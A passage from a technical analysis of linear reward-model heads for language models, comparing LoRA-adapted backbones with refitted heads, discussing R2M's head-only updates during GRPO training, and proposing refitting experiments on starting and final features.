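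| Adapted with LoRA | Five new heads | 66.02% | 68.06% |

Adapting the backbone improved the five-head model by 1.3 points at the smaller size and 2.1 at the larger. Each average probably has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the improvement is likely real but modest. New heads on the pretrained backbone scored about 3.5 points higher than the adapted model with its original head at both sizes. Changing the features therefore mattered less than changing what the heads learned from and which features they could use.

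The new heads had two advantages over the original one. They learned from scores that two stronger language models gave each response, and they read six layers instead of one. The table therefore does not show how much the original head would have gained from refitting on the same preference labels and features.

The simplest linear theory also doesn't fit this second stage well. The heads take 30,720 features as input in the smaller model and 49,152 in the larger, but they were trained on only 18,800 responses. The d/n bound is uninformative when there are more features than responses. Restricting the heads to the last layer cut the number of features to a sixth but lowered the averages by only 0.84 and 0.18 points. This suggests that the raw number of features matters little and that an effective dimension would be a better guide.

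The responses used to fit the heads also came from the comparisons used to adapt the backbone. Their labels were new, so the label noise may have been mostly independent of the features. But training may have separated these responses more clearly than it would separate new ones, and a head fitted to them could then give weight to differences that are weaker in other responses. The results are compatible with the conditional claim, but testing it would require measuring how the error falls as more fresh labels are added.

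### Updating only the head during reinforcement learning

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* keeps the reward model's backbone frozen while the policy trains. The main method, R2M, updates the head and an attention module that brings in the policy's hidden states. One baseline updates only the head. The table shows how often judges preferred responses from the policy trained with GRPO to reference responses. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

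| Policy and test | Frozen reward model | Head updated | Head and module updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.7% | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 29.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, TL;DR summaries | 75.2% | 67.0% | 81.0% |

Updating the head alone helped slightly in chat and hurt in summarization. With another algorithm, RLOO, the pattern was the same.

These updates use no new human labels. In each round, the policy samples several responses to a prompt, and the response the reward model scores highest becomes the preferred one and the response it scores lowest becomes the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry part of the update moves w in the direction φ(highest) − φ(lowest), so it reinforces the ranking w already gives.

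Suppose a head gives a weight of 1 to quality and 0.5 to apologies, which should have no weight. A response with quality 1 and two apologies scores 2, and a response with quality 1.5 and no apologies scores 1.5. Training the head to prefer the first response raises the weight on apologies and lowers the weight on quality. More responses of the same kind would make the error worse.

It is unclear whether this explains the drop in summarization. Training there used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for about 120 rounds. If an optimizer like Adam made one update per round, each head weight could have moved by at most about 0.00006. That seems too little to cause an eight-point drop, although several updates per round would allow larger changes.

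The experiment does not test the conditional claim, because the theorem of Zhu and colleagues assumes labels that come from a true reward plus independent noise, and these labels come from the head itself. R2M raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 72.3% to between 77% and 79% with the backbone frozen, but it also gave the model new inputs.

### Comparing heads on the starting and final features

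Inspecting a trained reward model can show which features its training run produced, but not which features a run on different data would have produced or which ones the next run will produce. Comparing two models doesn't solve this if they differ in several ways at once. The Skywork model and ArmoRM, for example, differ in their training data, starting backbones and heads.

A more informative check would refit one linear head on the features from before full fine-tuning and another on the features from after it. This would need separate sets of fresh comparisons for fitting the heads, choosing how strongly to regularize them, and testing them. Both heads should use the same layer and the same comparisons.

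If the new head does better on the final features than on the starting ones, training has made the features more useful to a linear head. If it also does better than the model's own head on the final features, joint training did not give the model's own head the best linear fit for the new comparisons. If both heads perform about equally well on the final features and give similar score gaps, a linear analysis describes the end result well, even though it would not have predicted the features.

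Refitting the head with different numbers of comparisons would test how quickly the excess loss on the final features falls. With little regularization, the classical limit predicts that this loss roughly halves each time the number of comparisons doubles. Observing that would be direct evidence for the conditional claim. If the loss instead levels off well above what full fine-tuning achieves on the same test pairs, limited data for the head is not the main problem.

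The check would take little computation beyond the original training run, because a researcher can store both sets of features and fit each head in minutes. Le and colleagues did part of this check by refitting heads on their trained students, but they did not fit a head on the original backbone.

One could test how much the usefulness of the features depends on the training data by fine-tuning a second copy of the backbone on different preference data and fitting its head on the same fresh comparisons. The result would apply only to the datasets tried, and predicting the features for a new dataset would still require a theory of how they change.
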